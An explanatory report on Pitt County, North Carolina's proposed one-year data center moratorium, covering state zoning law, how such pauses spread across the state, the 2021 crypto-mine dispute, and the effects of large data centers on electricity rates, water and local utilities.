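# Pitt County, North Carolina's Proposed One-Year Freeze on Data Centers

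## Data centers and county control of land in North Carolina

Pitt County is in eastern North Carolina, around the city of Greenville. In October 2026, its commissioners voted to hold a public hearing on a one-year moratorium on new data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers that store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI models. During a moratorium, a government temporarily stops accepting and approving applications for a specified kind of project. Pitt's would apply only to the county's unincorporated area, the land outside every city and town. Dozens of other North Carolina governments adopted similar pauses during 2026.

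### From the server closet to the campus

The City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) applies the term "data center" to anything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone facility built for a technology giant. Durham County has 15 to 20 data centers, according to its deputy manager, Jones (2026), in *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*. Most are either "enterprise" centers, which one company runs for its own use, or "edge" centers, which are small sites close to their users. Durham's commissioners considered stopping all new data centers but exempted those under 100,000 square feet because they worried about the effect on companies that need small ones.

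They wanted to stop hyperscale data centers, which are very large facilities for major cloud or AI companies such as Google, Amazon or Meta. Jones gives 200,000 square feet as the usual minimum and says many run into the millions. In Charlotte, neighbors fought a center of up to 40,000 square feet, smaller than a football field, as Axios reported in *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* (2026). The city had approved campuses of 1.2 million and 2.34 million square feet, the larger with about 54 acres of floor space, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026).

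Floor area is a poor guide to electricity use, so utilities and developers measure a data center's size in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts, and the figure is normally the most power the data center can draw at one moment. Central Pines Regional Council's guide for local governments around Raleigh, *Defining Data Centers* (2026), puts older hyperscale sites at 20 to 50 MW when they first connected to the grid. Utilities now receive requests for AI campuses of 300 to 1,000 MW. A 300 MW campus running at full power around the clock would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes.

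AI computing halls fit more equipment into less floor space, so a limit based on square footage may allow a small building that uses a lot of electricity. Greensboro set the threshold for its own pause at 10 MW instead.

Epoch AI's running list, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had a capacity of 946 MW, which made it the largest AI data center then in operation. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. By November, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed Colossus 2 at about 1,037 MW. The order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4, and the gap between these two is much smaller than that. The figures cover only computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment typically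 add another 20 to 40 percent at peak, so a county board should ask whether a developer's megawatt figure includes them.

### Why developers look at rural counties

Thomae (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* that North Carolina had at least 93 operating data centers in June 2026, some more than a decade old. Developers had announced more than 20 new projects in the state since the start of 2025, mostly because of demand for AI. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Intelligence identified more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced in North America and elsewhere since early 2021. North America accounted for 80 percent of the power in the 2025 proposals.

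Large data centers are pushed out of cities by their need for land and power. According to Central Pines Regional Council, recent projects have taken 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt. At that rate, a 300 MW campus needs 150 to 450 acres and a 1,000 MW campus as many as 1,500. Few cities have an empty tract that large, let alone one near a high-voltage transmission line. Farm counties often do, and the prospect of a larger tax base gives their commissioners a reason to consider these projects, though it doesn't always persuade them. When Davie County adopted a one-year pause in July 2026, a commissioner objected to a 600-acre industrial campus "of any kind" in a rural county, whether it held computers or made widgets, as Public Radio East reported in *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

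Gates County, on the Virginia border in the state's northeast, adopted a pause in December 2025 after its staff heard that developers were exploring the region, according to *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), an online tracker of these measures. In nearby Northampton County, commissioners considered a moratorium in May. Atwater (2026) reports that some residents there said officials had repeatedly withheld information about industrial projects and incentive deals.

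Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank in Raleigh, expects most local pauses to have little practical effect because he thinks few places have all the power, transmission, water and land that a large site needs. He made this argument in *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, published in the foundation's Carolina Journal. The tracker provides some evidence for his view. Of the 12 temporary data center pauses it showed in force at the end of April 2026, only three were prompted by a specific project. Those were in Chatham County, Rowan County and the town of Apex, where the developer had already withdrawn. Officials in the town of Clyde had not received even an inquiry. Still, if a county waits for an application before writing data center rules, its existing rules may govern that application.

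### Who decides

North Carolina's counties and towns have only the powers that the state legislature gives them. Chapter 160D of the state's General Statutes lets them regulate development and sets out where each may do so. A city or town regulates development inside its limits. It may also do so in an extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ) just outside them, which can extend a mile, or up to three miles for larger cities if the county agrees. The county regulates development on all other land.

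A county pause does not apply within a town's jurisdiction. Yadkin County, west of Winston-Salem, adopted a two-year pause in August 2026, but two data center projects in the town of Yadkinville continued, as Laissle (2026) reported in *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium*.

A landowner may also ask a town to annex a property, and if the town does so, its rules replace the county's. In 2026, a developer asked for annexation of a data center site in southeast Raleigh, then withdrew the request in August after residents took all 30 public comment slots, according to TradesmenUp, a recruiting firm for the building trades. Pitt County contains Greenville and several smaller towns, and a county pause alone would not stop landowners from seeking annexation.

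The state legislature has authority over local governments, and in 2026 it considered H 1189, which would have halted all state and local permits for data centers of 100 MW or more from August 2026 to August 2028 (UNC School of Government, *Bill Summary for H 1189 (2025-2026)*). The bill never left the House Rules Committee. Another bill, which would have required sound studies for data centers of that size and statewide standards for their water use, passed the House and stalled in the Senate. That left most siting decisions to counties and towns, but a 2024 law significantly restricts them. The law, passed as part of a Hurricane Helene relief bill, keeps local governments from "down-zoning" land. Axios (2026) noted that many local governments told reporters they could not exclude data centers because of it.

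### One parcel, three routes to approval

A county that zones its land divides it into districts, such as agricultural, residential and light industrial, and lists the uses it allows in each. Many counties keep these lists in a unified development ordinance (UDO), a single local law that combines zoning, subdivision and related building rules. State law does not require counties to zone, and some, especially in the mountains, leave much of their land unzoned.

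A company might want to build a 300 MW data center campus on 400 acres of soybean fields next to a transmission line, outside any town or town's extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ).

Suppose first that the field is in an industrial district where the UDO allows data centers by right. The company files a site plan, and county planners check it against the written standards, such as those for distance from the property line, building height, landscaped buffers and stormwater drainage. If the plan meets them, the planners must approve it. The commissioners don't vote, there is no public hearing, and the neighbors may not learn of the project until grading starts.

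If the UDO allows data centers in that district only with a special use permit, a board, which may be the commissioners themselves, holds a hearing similar to a small trial. Witnesses testify under oath, and the board must decide on their evidence. Typical standards are that the project will not endanger public safety or lower the value of adjoining property, and that it will fit its surroundings. If the company proves that it meets the standards, the board must grant the permit, though it can attach conditions. Residents' anger alone does not justify a refusal, but testimony against the project from an appraiser or acoustic engineer might. Henderson County began requiring special use permits for cryptocurrency mines after a 60-day pause in 2023, and its code now limits their noise and how close they can be to neighbors.

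A soybean field is probably in a zoning district that doesn't allow data centers at all, so the company would have to ask the county commissioners to rezone the land. An ordinary rezoning would open all 400 acres to every use allowed in the new district, which a nervous board may be reluctant to approve. The company would therefore probably seek a conditional rezoning, which ties the land to one plan and to conditions that both the owner and the county accept, such as limits on building height or on noise at the property line. The commissioners hold a public hearing and vote as legislators, so they can refuse simply because they think the site is wrong for the use, without finding that the company failed to meet a specific standard.

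Many ordinances in 2026 did not fit neatly into any of these cases because their drafters had not considered data centers. Kings Mountain's 2021 UDO did not define them, and Wendell had no definition either. Charlotte's UDO puts them in a category that also includes telephone switching systems. If an ordinance doesn't mention data centers, planners may have to decide which listed use a proposal most resembles. If they choose "warehouse", a 300 MW campus could be allowed by right.

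A moratorium suspends all three routes because the government stops accepting or approving rezoning requests, special use permits and site plans. Its effect depends on the parcel. Where the land needs a rezoning, the commissioners could have refused anyway, so the moratorium mostly spares them a contested decision. On land where data centers are allowed by right, it may be the county's only way to block a plan that meets the standards. A moratorium cannot stop a project whose owner has a vested right, which is the legal right to finish under the rules in force when the government approved the project or the owner substantially began it. State law also sets conditions that a county must meet before it can adopt a moratorium.

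### How far the pauses had spread by autumn 2026

By January 2024, five western North Carolina counties had paused cryptocurrency mines, which, like data centers, are buildings full of computers. Gates County's pause on data centers, in December 2025, was one of the first. Chatham County and the town of Canton followed on the same day in February 2026. By the end of April, *North Carolina Moratoria* listed 13 measures in force: a permanent ban in Clay County and temporary pauses in five counties and seven cities and towns. Nine of the 12 pauses were to last a year, the length that Pitt County later proposed.

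In early September 2026, the North State Journal counted data center moratoriums in 14 North Carolina counties and 20 municipalities, up from 11 and 17 a month earlier, according to TradesmenUp. Another tracker listed 32 active measures at about the same time, but its total included pauses on cryptocurrency mines and battery storage. The state has 100 counties and more than 500 cities and towns, so most local governments had no moratorium.

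A later count is higher but ambiguous. When Mooresville, north of Charlotte, adopted a 12-month pause in November, the television station WJZY counted 56 other "municipalities" that had adopted one, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026). If WJZY meant only cities and towns, their number had nearly tripled in two months. More probably, the station used the word loosely and included counties, which would bring the total to 57, up from 34 in early September. The count may also include pauses that had already expired.

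The pauses varied in length, even between neighbors. WFAE (2026) listed pauses of six months in Raleigh, nine months in Durham County, a year in Chatham and Harnett counties, and 18 months in the town of Cary. Johnston, Person and Franklin counties, in the same area, had no pause, so a developer facing one in Raleigh could still apply in those counties.

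## Pitt County's proposed one-year pause

Pitt County's commissioners took up data centers in August 2026, but residents had already fought over a cryptocurrency company's computing facility in 2021. The company tried to build under the county's zoning, gave up, and tried again inside Greenville. A pause that covers only the county's own territory would still let companies try to build in Greenville.

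### Compute North tries the county, then the city

In the fall of 2021, Compute North, a Minnesota technology company, asked for a special use permit to mine cryptocurrency across from Belvoir Elementary School in Belvoir, an unincorporated community northwest of Greenville. Residents said the machines would be loud and use huge amounts of electricity, and in early November the company asked to withdraw its application, according to Dunn (2021), in *Compute North turns its back on Pitt County facility following push back*. Because of the withdrawal, the county did not rule on whether such a facility met its standards.

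*Mining for Cryptocurrencies, Extracting from Communities* (Ihuka, 2024), a thesis at East Carolina University in Greenville, later examined the protests. It is part of the research on environmental justice, which studies why polluting facilities so often end up near poor and minority communities. Most of that research has dealt with landfills, incinerators and other waste sites, so a crypto mine was an unusual case.

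By January 2022, Compute North had a $55 million proposal for Greenville itself, and opponents again complained about noise and electricity, according to Sound Rivers' *Pitt County residents push back against cryptocurrency mining facility* (2022). Sound Rivers is a nonprofit that works to protect the Neuse and Tar-Pamlico rivers. Jill Howell, the Pamlico-Tar Riverkeeper, also objected to zoning changes "propelled forward by certain industries", which in her view can harm a community to benefit one business.

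Greenville's city council voted 4-2 to amend its zoning and allow "modular data processing centers" in industrial areas. INDY Week, a Durham newspaper, reported 15 promised jobs in an article that was openly scornful of the decision.

Compute North never built in Pitt County, and it filed for bankruptcy in September 2022. Activists count this as a win. Rania Masri, co-director of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network (NCEJN), said that when Edgecombe County residents were fighting a data center in late 2025, Don Cavellini reminded them that a group called NOTRA had already stopped one in Pitt. The company backed out at Belvoir within weeks of the protests, which supports Cavellini's claim. In Greenville, it's harder to tell how much the protests stopped the project and how much the company's running out of money did.

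If Greenville's zoning amendment remains in force, a company could apply to put modular computing units in one of the city's industrial districts as a listed use, even during a county moratorium. It is less clear whether a hyperscale building would fit a category that the city wrote for modular units.

### From August to October 2026

Data centers were not an issue at the commissioners' public meetings at the start of 2026. On January 12, nobody spoke during the public comment period, and the open agenda ranged from tax collection to ambulance fees, according to the Pitt County Board of Commissioners' *Monday, 12 January 2026 Minutes* (2026).

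On August 17, the board discussed how much energy and water data centers use. It told staff to report on the county's current ordinances and on options for a moratorium while the county updated its unified development ordinance (UDO). This account comes from *Pitt County Board of Commissioners Meeting 08/17/2026* (2026), an automated summary by Govly, a company that helps businesses find government contracts. The summary is probably right about the subject and the request for a report, but the board's minutes would be the authority on exactly what the commissioners asked for.

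The mention of the UDO gives the pause a purpose and, in principle, an end point. Pitt has been working from a separate 269-page zoning ordinance, so the UDO is probably a new code that will absorb it. The county has also replaced its comprehensive plan, which sets out how it wants its land to develop, and a new development code usually follows a new plan. *Envision Pitt County 2045* states that the previous plan dated from December 2011 and that the state requires an updated one for a county to enact and enforce zoning.

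However, rewriting a whole code often takes more than a year. To have data center rules in place before a one-year pause ends, Pitt County may have to write them before the rest of the new code and adopt them as an amendment to the existing ordinance.

Residents kept up the pressure after the August meeting. NCEJN's *Pitt County Board of Commissioners Meeting*, an event notice, urged people to attend the board's September 14 session because residents were "mobilizing to ensure the county institutes strict ordinances" on data centers. NCEJN was asking for permanent rules, and its notice did not mention a moratorium. A pause would give staff time to write strict rules, but a county can adopt either one without the other.

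In October, the commissioners voted unanimously to schedule a public hearing on a one-year moratorium on new data center development (Weston, 2026, *Temporary freeze on data centers could soon take effect in Pitt County*). The vote followed heavy lobbying by people who feared that massive projects would move into the unincorporated areas. It probably took place on Monday, October 19, since the board normally meets on Monday evenings and Public Radio East published the story early on Tuesday, October 20.

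Two neighboring counties had already adopted pauses. Beaufort County, to the east, approved a one-year pause earlier that month (Weston, 2026, *Beaufort County approves one-year moratorium on data center developments*), and Edgecombe County, to the northwest, approved a two-year pause (Sound Rivers, *Edgecombe Co passes 2 year data center moratorium*).

The unanimous vote in Pitt was for a public hearing and did not commit any commissioner to the pause, so it is weaker evidence of support than it sounds. A commissioner who opposes a moratorium can still vote to hear from the public about one, and refusing would have been awkward after weeks of lobbying.

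As of December 5, 2026, that vote is the last confirmed step. The date of the hearing, how each commissioner voted afterward, if they voted, and the start of any moratorium are unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether a pause is in force or the proposal failed.

State law requires published notice before a hearing on the pause, which made a date before November unlikely. If the commissioners adopted the pause in November 2026, it would run until November 2027. If the decision came in December instead, the board might be slightly different, because some of its nine seats were on the November ballot and newly elected commissioners take office in December.

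### Which land the pause would cover

A Pitt County moratorium would apply only outside Greenville and the nine smaller municipalities. That area includes most of the county's roughly 650 square miles, but about half of the county's people live in Greenville.

The moratorium would also not apply in a town's extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ), which is unincorporated land that residents think of as "the county" but that the town zones. Someone who lives a mile outside Greenville may pay no city taxes and have no vote for the city council, even though the city decides whether a data center can be built next door.

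The responsibilities can overlap, as they do in Farmville, in the west of the county. In January 2026, the commissioners approved agreements under which county inspectors enforce the building code in Farmville and its extraterritorial jurisdiction, and county planners administer the town's flood rules there. The county charges the town nothing and keeps the fees. According to the Pitt County Board of Commissioners, deputy county manager Tim Corley told the board that the county already did this work for every municipality except Greenville and Winterville.

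In most Pitt towns, a data center would need a building permit from a county office, but that does not give the county a veto. A building inspector checks wiring, structure and fire safety, and the town decides through zoning whether a data center can be built on the land. If Farmville approved one during a county pause, the county's inspectors would presumably have to process the permit as usual. For a moratorium to cover such a project, Farmville would have to adopt it.

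State law lets a town hand its planning and zoning to the county, as some very small towns do, and the county's rules could then apply inside that town. A pause written for "unincorporated areas" might not cover such a town, but one written for the county's whole planning jurisdiction would.

The moratorium's effect also depends on how it defines a data center. Durham County and Greensboro exempted smaller ones. Weston describes Pitt's proposal as covering new data center development, and any size threshold is unconfirmed. A broad definition would probably do less unintended harm in Pitt than in Durham, because the organizations most likely to want a small data center, such as East Carolina University and the hospital system ECU Health, have their main campuses in Greenville, where the county's moratorium wouldn't apply.

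The county would also need to define "new." A moratorium could allow an existing business to add a server room, or it could prohibit that too. The county would have to say what happens to an application that is complete but undecided when the pause begins, which depends partly on state law.

### What would happen to an application without a pause

Three parts of Pitt County's *Zoning Ordinance* would govern a data center proposal. Section 15 defines terms, Section 5 lists the permitted uses, and Section 8 adds development standards for individual uses. If the ordinance has no entry for data centers, planners would have to choose the closest listed use.

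The Belvoir case is the best available guide to how Pitt County would handle a data center. In 2021, Compute North had to seek a special use permit for its crypto mine, so the county did not treat the mine as a by-right use on that land. But the case involved one site in one district, under the ordinance as it stood five years ago, so it doesn't establish what the county would do with a 300 MW campus on industrial land today.

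In Pitt County, the Board of Adjustment grants special use permits, according to the county's *Land Use Zoning*. The board's members are appointed, and the elected commissioners have no vote. A moratorium is therefore more valuable to the commissioners than it would be in a county where they grant these permits themselves. If a data center needed only a special use permit, the commissioners could not approve or reject it, however hard their constituents lobbied them. A moratorium would let them keep the application from reaching the board until they had rewritten the standards the board applies.

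Rezonings go to the county commissioners. The county publishes a notice 10 to 25 days before the hearing, posts a sign on the property, and sends letters to the affected owners and to everyone who owns land within 500 feet. That distance is sensible for most of the rezonings the board considers. On August 17, the same evening as the data center discussion, the board approved conditional rezonings for a barber shop and for RV and boat storage, according to Govly.

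A data center campus is much larger. A square 400-acre tract is about 4,200 feet on each side, and in farm country only a few people may own land within 500 feet of it. A family half a mile away would have to notice the sign or read the legal notices to learn of a proposal. This may be one reason residents wanted the commissioners to act before anyone applied.

State law exempts working farms from county zoning, so a farmer can put up a barn or grain bin without a zoning permit. The exemption covers only farm uses and does not extend to a data center built on part of a field, even if the rest stays in soybeans.

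### Whether a project was waiting

Neither Weston nor Govly names a data center project in Pitt County. Residents lobbied against possible large projects, and the board's instruction to staff was about ordinances and options. This evidence suggests that the proposed pause was preventive, like most of those North Carolina governments had adopted by the spring of 2026.

A developer may have been looking at Pitt County even though no project was public. North Carolina law lets a county board meet in private to discuss a company that may locate or expand in its area. Pitt's commissioners went into closed session on January 12 for economic development, among other reasons, and the minutes do not name a company. Such sessions are routine and are not evidence of a data center proposal. But they help explain why residents might not be reassured when nobody has filed an application, especially after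 people in Northampton County complained that their officials had withheld information about industrial projects.

Pitt County and Greenville have also discussed an industrial megasite, a large tract that governments prepare with roads and utilities before they have a buyer. No documented link between the megasite and a data center has emerged, but several hundred acres with heavy electric service would suit a data center as well as a car plant. If the county wants only one of these, it needs rules that distinguish them before it markets the land.

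Pitt also has reasons to keep looking for large employers. The January minutes describe it as a Tier 1 county, the state's category for its 40 most economically distressed counties. A commissioner could worry about data centers and still hesitate to tell investors that the county is closed for a year. A moratorium limited to data centers would keep the county open to other industries, though the megasite would lose one class of possible buyer during the pause.

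### Who supplies the electricity and water

Several utilities supply electricity in Pitt County. The city-owned Greenville Utilities Commission provides electricity, water, sewer service and natural gas in Greenville and much of the surrounding county. Farmville, Ayden and Winterville run their own electric systems. Pitt & Greene Electric Membership Corporation, a customer-owned cooperative based in Farmville, serves rural customers in the west, and other suppliers cover other parts of the county.

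A developer would therefore first have to find out which utility serves a particular parcel. In Greenville Utilities' territory, a very large request for power would also involve the utility's suppliers. Greenville Utilities buys its power through the North Carolina Eastern Municipal Power Agency, a group of cities and towns that includes Farmville and Ayden, and the agency buys from Duke Energy.

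A zoning moratorium does not stop any of these utilities from talking to a data center company. During the year, a developer could buy an option on land, ask for a study of the electric connection, negotiate a price for power, and be ready to apply the day the pause ended. The county would need to have its new rules in force by then. Otherwise, the developer could apply under the old ordinance, having lost little from the pause.

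Greenville Utilities takes its water from the Tar River and treats it. It also sells water in bulk to other systems, including those of Farmville and Greene County. Several nonprofit water corporations supply rural parts of Pitt County.

Wells are a limited alternative. Pitt and Greene are in the Central Coastal Plain Capacity Use Area, a group of 15 counties where the state has restricted groundwater use since 2002 because pumping was drawing down the deep aquifers. Pumping more than 100,000 gallons a day there requires a state permit. A data center that evaporates a lot of water for cooling would probably have to buy it from a public system, which in this area often gets its water from Greenville. The utility's decision whether to serve the data center could matter as much as the county's zoning.

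### Farmville and Greene County

Farmville had discussed a data center moratorium by mid-August 2026. Residents in Greene County, which adjoins Pitt to the southwest, cited that discussion when they asked their commissioners for a pause, according to Neuse News' *Residents urge Greene County commissioners to consider data center moratorium* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether Farmville's town board adopted one. If it did, the town's pause would cover its limits and extraterritorial jurisdiction, and the county's would cover the farmland beyond. If it did not, a developer facing a county pause could look for a site within Farmville's jurisdiction or ask the town to annex one.

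The Greene County residents spoke on August 17, the same day that Pitt's commissioners asked their staff for a report. One of them proposed a pause of 12 to 24 months. Speakers asked how much farmland and cooling water a data center would need, whether the utilities had enough capacity, and what noise or air pollution its backup generators would produce. They also mentioned a possible project near Burnett Road. Neuse News gives no developer, size or application for it, so it should count as a rumor until one of those details is reported.

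Greene's commissioners had no data center item on their agenda and took no action on the subject, such as asking staff to prepare a moratorium or setting a date to discuss one. Their only decision about industrial land that evening, made after a closed session, was to accept $890,000 for the Wastenburg Industrial Park from a Pitt County developer that plans to divide it into about 74 house lots.

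The two boards heard similar worries on the same day. Pitt's commissioners asked for a report and two months later voted to hold a hearing, while Greene's residents left without a commitment. If Pitt adopts a pause and Greene does not, a developer who wants land in this part of the state could look a few miles southwest in Greene and might still ask for water that comes from Greenville.

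## What a large data center would mean for power, water, noise and taxes

Nobody had named a specific project when residents took their fears about data centers to Pitt County's commissioners, so there is no application to check those fears against. A 100 MW site is a reasonable example to use instead. It would be small for an AI campus, but all of North Carolina's data centers had a combined capacity of only about 800 MW at the end of 2025, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Sales & Use Tax Exemptions for Data Centers* (2026). Developers had another 6,300 MW planned or under construction.

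Charlotte has studied the effects more formally than most governments in the state. It worked with the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organization, on a report about the known impacts of data centers and how other local governments are responding. The city says the report assesses some environmental effects specific to Charlotte but makes no direct recommendations for the city's rules. In August, city staff gave a council committee their own list of impacts in *Data Centers Update* (2026). The list is useful for understanding the trade-offs but has almost no numbers. Better numbers come from tax memos, rate cases and the few companies that publish what they use.

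### As much electricity as every home in the county

A 100 MW site running constantly would use 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. The average North Carolina home uses between 12 and 13 MWh a year, according to federal statistics, so the site would use as much electricity as 67,000 to 73,000 homes. Pitt County has about 70,000 households.

Data centers don't run at full power all the time. For its tax estimates, the North Carolina Department of Commerce assumed that a hyperscale site averages 75 percent of its capacity and a building shared by several tenants averages 57 percent. At 75 percent, the 100 MW site would use 657,000 MWh a year, as much electricity as 50,000 to 55,000 homes use. Dominion Energy, which serves the large cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, puts the average there at around 90 percent.

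Published comparisons with homes vary, mostly because they assume different amounts of electricity use per home. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* equates 100 MW with 80,000 homes, which fits the national average. Homes in North Carolina use more because so many rely on electricity for both heating and cooling. A World Resources Institute article on national trends compares the power demand of one modern AI site to that of 100,000 homes.

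### How one customer can raise or lower everyone's bill

Most of a utility's costs are fixed. It has to pay for its power plants, its lines and the people who maintain them, however much electricity it sells.

Take an invented utility that sells 2 million MWh a year and has fixed costs of $100 million, so that each MWh has to cover $50 of them. Then a data center starts buying 876,000 MWh a year at the same rates as everyone else. What happens next depends on how much the utility has to build:

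| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Sales per year | Fixed cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $100 million | 2.0 million MWh | $50 |
| Existing plants and lines are enough | $100 million | 2.9 million MWh | $35 |
| New plants and lines cost $40 million a year | $140 million | 2.9 million MWh | $49 |
| New plants and lines cost $60 million a year | $160 million | 2.9 million MWh | $56 |
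| The utility spends $40 million a year and the data center never opens | $140 million | 2.0 million MWh | $70 |

Data centers could lower or raise other customers' power bills. Bill Norton, a spokesperson for Duke Energy, the state's largest electric utility, told WUNC (2026) that sharing fixed costs among more customers "can drive costs down over time." Amelia Covington, a Raleigh resident, told the station that she worried about households "stuck paying the bill" for data centers and gas plants.

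In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared retail electricity prices across the states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. That is a correlation, and many utilities still had spare capacity to sell in those years. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in December 2024 that data centers were paying their share of costs under the rates at the time, but that building enough power plants and lines for the expected growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Both findings can be true, because growing demand can use up a utility's spare capacity. The National League of Cities' *Key Questions for Considering a Data Center in Your Community* (2026) calls the evidence "mixed" on whether data centers are the main cause of rising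 rates, and notes that the effects depend on each utility's policies.

Duke is now planning extensive construction. In its 2025 resource plan for the Carolinas, the company forecast that demand would grow eight times as fast over the next 15 years as it had over the previous 15, according to S&P Global (2025). It expected bills to rise about 2.1 percent a year through 2035. Duke plans to spend a total of $103 billion across all its states, Fortune (2026) reported.

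The first increases are larger than 2.1 percent. On November 16, 2026, the North Carolina Utilities Commission, which regulates Duke's rates, approved average increases of 3.7 percent a year for two years at Duke Energy Carolinas and 3.4 percent at Duke Energy Progress, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026). The new rates start January 1, 2027.

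Those averages probably understate what households will pay, because they include industrial customers. When Duke Energy Carolinas proposed its 3.7 percent settlement in July, Attorney General Jeff Jackson's office calculated that residential customers would pay about 9.5 percent more over the two years. Duke had first asked for 18 percent (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*).

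Data centers account for only part of the increase. Duke also has to serve new factories and a growing population and, like any utility, replace old equipment. A flyer by NCEJN (2026), the group that campaigned for strict rules in Pitt, overstates the connection by attributing about 80 percent of Duke's "projected energy demand" to data centers. That figure could be right for the growth in demand but not for total demand, because even the full 6,300 MW in the state's pipeline would be a modest part of Duke's system.

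Much of that 6,300 MW pipeline may never open (bottom row of the table), because it includes early proposals that may lack land, power or zoning. Consumer advocates told McLaughlin that if a utility builds power plants based on overly optimistic forecasts, households could end up paying for them. But some of the demand is real. Duke had more than 5,000 MW of data centers under construction across its six states, according to Utility Dive.

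### Duke's new data center rate, and its limits in Pitt

Until 2026, Duke had confidential contracts with its largest customers. It told reporters that these generally included a minimum length, minimum monthly payments and fees for leaving early. After resisting a public rate for data centers for months, Duke proposed a "large load tariff" in late June that would charge data centers and other big customers a minimum bill for at least a decade, however little power they used, according to Canary Media's *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina*.

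In July, Duke signed a voluntary federal pledge that households would not pay for data centers' growth. The pledge commits companies to "build, bring, or buy" the new power they need and to pay for upgrades to the lines that serve them, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. Governor Josh Stein and Jackson wanted those promises written into rules the state could enforce.

Duke and data center operators agreed on a tariff in early October. Environmental groups said it fell short on key points (Turner, 2026, *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff*). One of them, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, wanted better cost tracking to ensure that data centers pay their share (Winckler, *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable*). But Attorney General Jackson called the deal a "massive step forward" (Turner, 2026, *NC Attorney General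 Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff*). The commission revised the terms for large data centers in its November orders.

A minimum bill works well when a data center never opens or uses half the power it promised, because the company keeps paying. It helps less in the case shown in the $56 row, where the data center uses all the power it asked for but pays less toward the new plants than they cost. Preventing that depends on how regulators divide the cost of new plants among households, businesses and data centers, which is why the environmental groups cared so much about tracking costs.

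In comments to North Carolina regulators, the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, wrote that rules should protect existing customers from stranded costs while giving data centers a "fair opportunity" to invest. Duke expects data centers to save its existing customers billions of dollars over time, according to T&D World's *Duke Energy Says Data Center Growth Will Deliver Long-Term Customer Savings*. Duke has considered showing these savings as a credit on bills, which would at least let customers check them.

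The Utilities Commission doesn't set rates for city-owned utilities or electric cooperatives, which serve much of Pitt County. A data center that bought power from Greenville Utilities, Farmville or the Pitt & Greene cooperative would not be on Duke's retail tariff, so any minimum bill or exit fee would have to be in the local utility's own rates or its contract with the data center.

A bad forecast would also be riskier for a small utility. Duke can spread the cost of one over millions of customers, whereas a town system might have a few thousand. To protect household bills, the most useful thing the commissioners could do during a pause might be to ask each local supplier what terms it would require of a 100 MW customer.

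SB 730, the data center bill that stalled in the state Senate, would have required contract terms to protect other customers. The House backed it 69-44 on its second reading in June, according to ABC11's *NC bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades* (2026). Its contract rules covered "electric public utilities," which in North Carolina generally excludes cities and cooperatives, so the bill might not have helped customers in Pitt County much.

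### Water depends mostly on the cooling system

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which has to be removed. In an evaporative system, warm water passes through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away, so the operator has to keep adding water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the equipment, and fans or chillers then release the heat into the air.

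Google's data center in Lenoir, in western North Carolina, consumed 327 million gallons of water in 2024, an average of about 890,000 gallons a day. The annual total comes from Google's sustainability report, which WSOC-TV cited, and is the best North Carolina figure for actual use.

A data center site under construction in Charlotte's University City area could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, about as much as 4,000 homes, city staff said in May (WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026)). Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026) reported that the site "uses" that amount, which makes a summer maximum sound like everyday use.

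Staff in Chatham County told their planning board that large facilities can use several million gallons a day. They also said that closed-loop cooling can cut freshwater use by 70 percent, though it costs more to run. These figures, in minutes of the Chatham County Planning Board (2026), came from staff research and not from a site in the county. Applying the 70 percent saving gives a rough idea of the difference:

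| | Evaporative cooling | With a 70 percent saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Lenoir site, 2024 average | 890,000 gallons a day | 270,000 gallons a day |
| University City site, summer maximum | 1.2 million gallons a day | 360,000 gallons a day |

The figures in the second column are calculations and don't describe either site's plans. Some newer designs would do better than 70 percent, because a sealed loop that releases heat through dry coolers needs little water after it is first filled.

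NCEJN's flyer also warns of water use of several million gallons a day, which is possible for a very large site with evaporative cooling. But its claims that data centers require fresh drinking water and that "the water cannot be recycled" are too strong. Closed-loop cooling systems recycle their water, and some data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, cool with treated wastewater. Most data centers do use drinking water, as the Chatham staff noted. Virginia's audit commission found that most data centers in that state used about as much water as a large office building or less, while a few used far more.

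Forest City, in the foothills west of Charlotte, has had a Meta data center since 2012. "We were shocked at how little water they used," town manager Janet Mason told WFAE. Amazon said in a statement to WSOC-TV that it prioritizes water efficiency "that exceeds industry standards." Outsiders can rarely check such statements in North Carolina, because state law keeps customers' water use out of public records. The utilities that serve the region's largest data centers declined to give the station specifics. A county that wants the numbers should get a promise to publish them before it approves a project.

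Even the reduced amounts in the table are well above the 100,000 gallons a day that a company in Pitt could pump from its own wells without a state permit. Evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days, when lawns and crops also need the most. The Tar River, which supplies Greenville's system, may be low on those days. In August 2026, 97 of the state's 100 counties were in drought conditions, according to NCEJN.

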